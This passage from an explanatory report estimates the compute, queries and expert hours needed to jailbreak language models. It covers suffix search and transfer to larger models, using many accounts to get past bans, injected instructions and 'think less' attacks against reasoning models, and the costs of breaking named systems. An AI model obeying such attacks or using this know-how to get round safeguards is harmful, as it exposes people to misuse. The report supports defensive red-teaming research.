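Searching on a smaller model can also reduce the compute needed. On a model with half a billion parameters, a 500-step run takes about $6.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs. Suppose every run succeeds on the smaller model, and 15% of the resulting suffixes also work on the 8-billion-parameter model, a rate similar to the one that *Risk Under Pressure* measured between two Qwen models. The expected search compute per success is then $4.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, less than a tenth of the original forecast without the algorithmic gain. This assumes that each new suffix has a 15% chance of working, regardless of earlier failures. If transfer fails for reasons specific to the request, further suffixes may keep failing.

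Transfer matters most for closed models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks that were found on small open-weight models and also worked on leading systems. Universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, further reduce the compute an attacker needs. The UK AI Security Institute found them for every system it had tested, although its experts didn't rely only on token search.

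A company can limit an attack in ways that FLOPs don't measure. Suppose a prompt succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the company closes an account after 20 suspicious requests. The attacker needs about 50 accounts on average, even though generating 1,000 replies from an 8-billion-parameter model takes only about $4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs, most of them on the company's computers. Obtaining accounts is then the main obstacle, so a forecast in FLOPs would make the attack look easier than it is.

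### Reasoning as a defence

Defenders can also use compute while a model is answering, by letting a reasoning model write out intermediate steps for longer before it replies. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini against attacks. They varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources, such as the length of the attack or the number of attempts, and did no adversarial training for the tasks.

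In one group of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked section of the prompt that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by seven. In another test, a model browsed a web page that contained planted instructions. More reasoning usually made these attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. In some cases the success rate rose at first, perhaps because following the attacker's instructions also takes some reasoning.

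Harmful requests were an important exception. An automated attacker often found a wording for which an answer didn't clearly break the rules, and more reasoning didn't stop this. Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for resisting an attack: the model must separate instructions from other text, clear rules must exist, the model must know them, and it must apply them correctly to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments show that reasoning can help with the last condition. Extra reasoning can't settle whether an ambiguous request is allowed if the rules don't cover it.

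These experiments don't include a standard suffix search, although one attack that optimized continuous vectors also became less successful with more reasoning. A suffix search should need more compute when the model reasons before answering. Normally the target comes directly after the prompt, so one forward pass over about 100 tokens gives the exact loss. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, the search has to process about 2,100 tokens per candidate, and a 500-step run rises from $10^{17}$ to about $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs. The reasoning may also differ each time, which makes the loss noisy.

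An attacker can avoid this extra compute with a suffix that makes the model skip its reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues introduced an attack intended to make models think less. The defence also adds compute to every ordinary reply, though reasoning often improves those replies too.

Whether reasoning helps also depends on whether the attacker can see it. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning made smaller open models more robust when the attacker saw only the final reply, but consistently made them less robust when the attacker could also read the reasoning. One likely reason is that a longer text has more chances to include harmful material. If each 100 tokens of reasoning had an independent 1% chance of including some, 1,000 tokens would have about a 10% chance and 10,000 tokens about a 63% chance. Wu and Xiang add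 that hiding the reasoning isn't always enough, because attackers may extract it or exploit the tools a model uses while reasoning.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. It proposes that reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, and that adversarial training can increase that resemblance. If so, a developer can't simply replace adversarial training with longer reasoning, and a forecast shouldn't multiply the benefits of the two as if they were independent.

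### Forecasts in queries

The forecasts of rare behaviours by Jones and colleagues measure the scale of an attack in queries instead of FLOPs. Besides the risk from the single most dangerous query, described earlier, the researchers forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each of $n$ queries gets one reply:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The chance that at least one query produces a given output can be high even if no single query is likely to do so. With 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing the output, the total chance is 63%. Forecasts of this total chance from 1,000 test queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries was off by a factor of about 300.

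The number of queries can be converted to FLOPs if the size of the model is known. On a model with 8 billion parameters, 90,000 replies of 256 tokens would take about $3.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, similar to the forecast of $5 \times 10^{17}$ for a suffix search. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because Jones and colleagues assume that the queries all come from the same distribution and don't adapt to the model, while a suffix search adapts at every step.

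They also tested whether forecasts could help an evaluator decide how to use compute. The evaluator could generate more attack queries with the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku or fewer with the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 test queries from each model picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options' probabilities of success differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Such forecasts can therefore identify large differences between attacks but are much less useful for close comparisons.

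Later work extends the approach to other measures of risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability that the most dangerous of $n$ unseen queries exceeds a chosen threshold. If one query in 10,000 exceeds it, a set of 50,000 almost certainly contains at least one that does. The estimate again depends on the test queries being representative of those people will send later.

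### Forecasts in expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak that makes a system answer reliably. In tests on biological misuse, they took 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later.

Only part of that increase is likely to last. The experts broke the first system with a publicly known method but had to develop a new one for the second. Once someone publishes a method, the next attacker may need only minutes to break the system, until the company fixes the weakness. The comparison also covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas, so it doesn't establish a trend for AI systems generally. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that experts took five hours to break safeguards against biological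 misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

More capable systems weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the difference between systems to the effort companies put into defences. Similarly, larger classifiers without adversarial training were not reliably more robust. A forecast based only on a model's size or capability would therefore miss much of what determines how much effort an attack takes.

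Expert time can't be converted directly into FLOPs, but its cost can be compared with the cost of compute. On a processor with a peak of $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per second and 30% utilization, the forecast $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs would take about 93 minutes. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is less than $5. Seven hours of an expert's time costs far more. For an open model of this size, the cost of compute is unlikely to stop a determined attacker. For a well-defended closed system, skill and access may matter more than compute.

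More recent tests also found large differences between systems. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours but couldn't verify how well OpenAI's later fixes worked. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of reliably getting a system to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but didn't break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The Grok and Gemini results are upper bounds on the cost of an attack. The Claude and GPT results set no upper bound, and a cheaper or better attack may exist that the testers didn't try.
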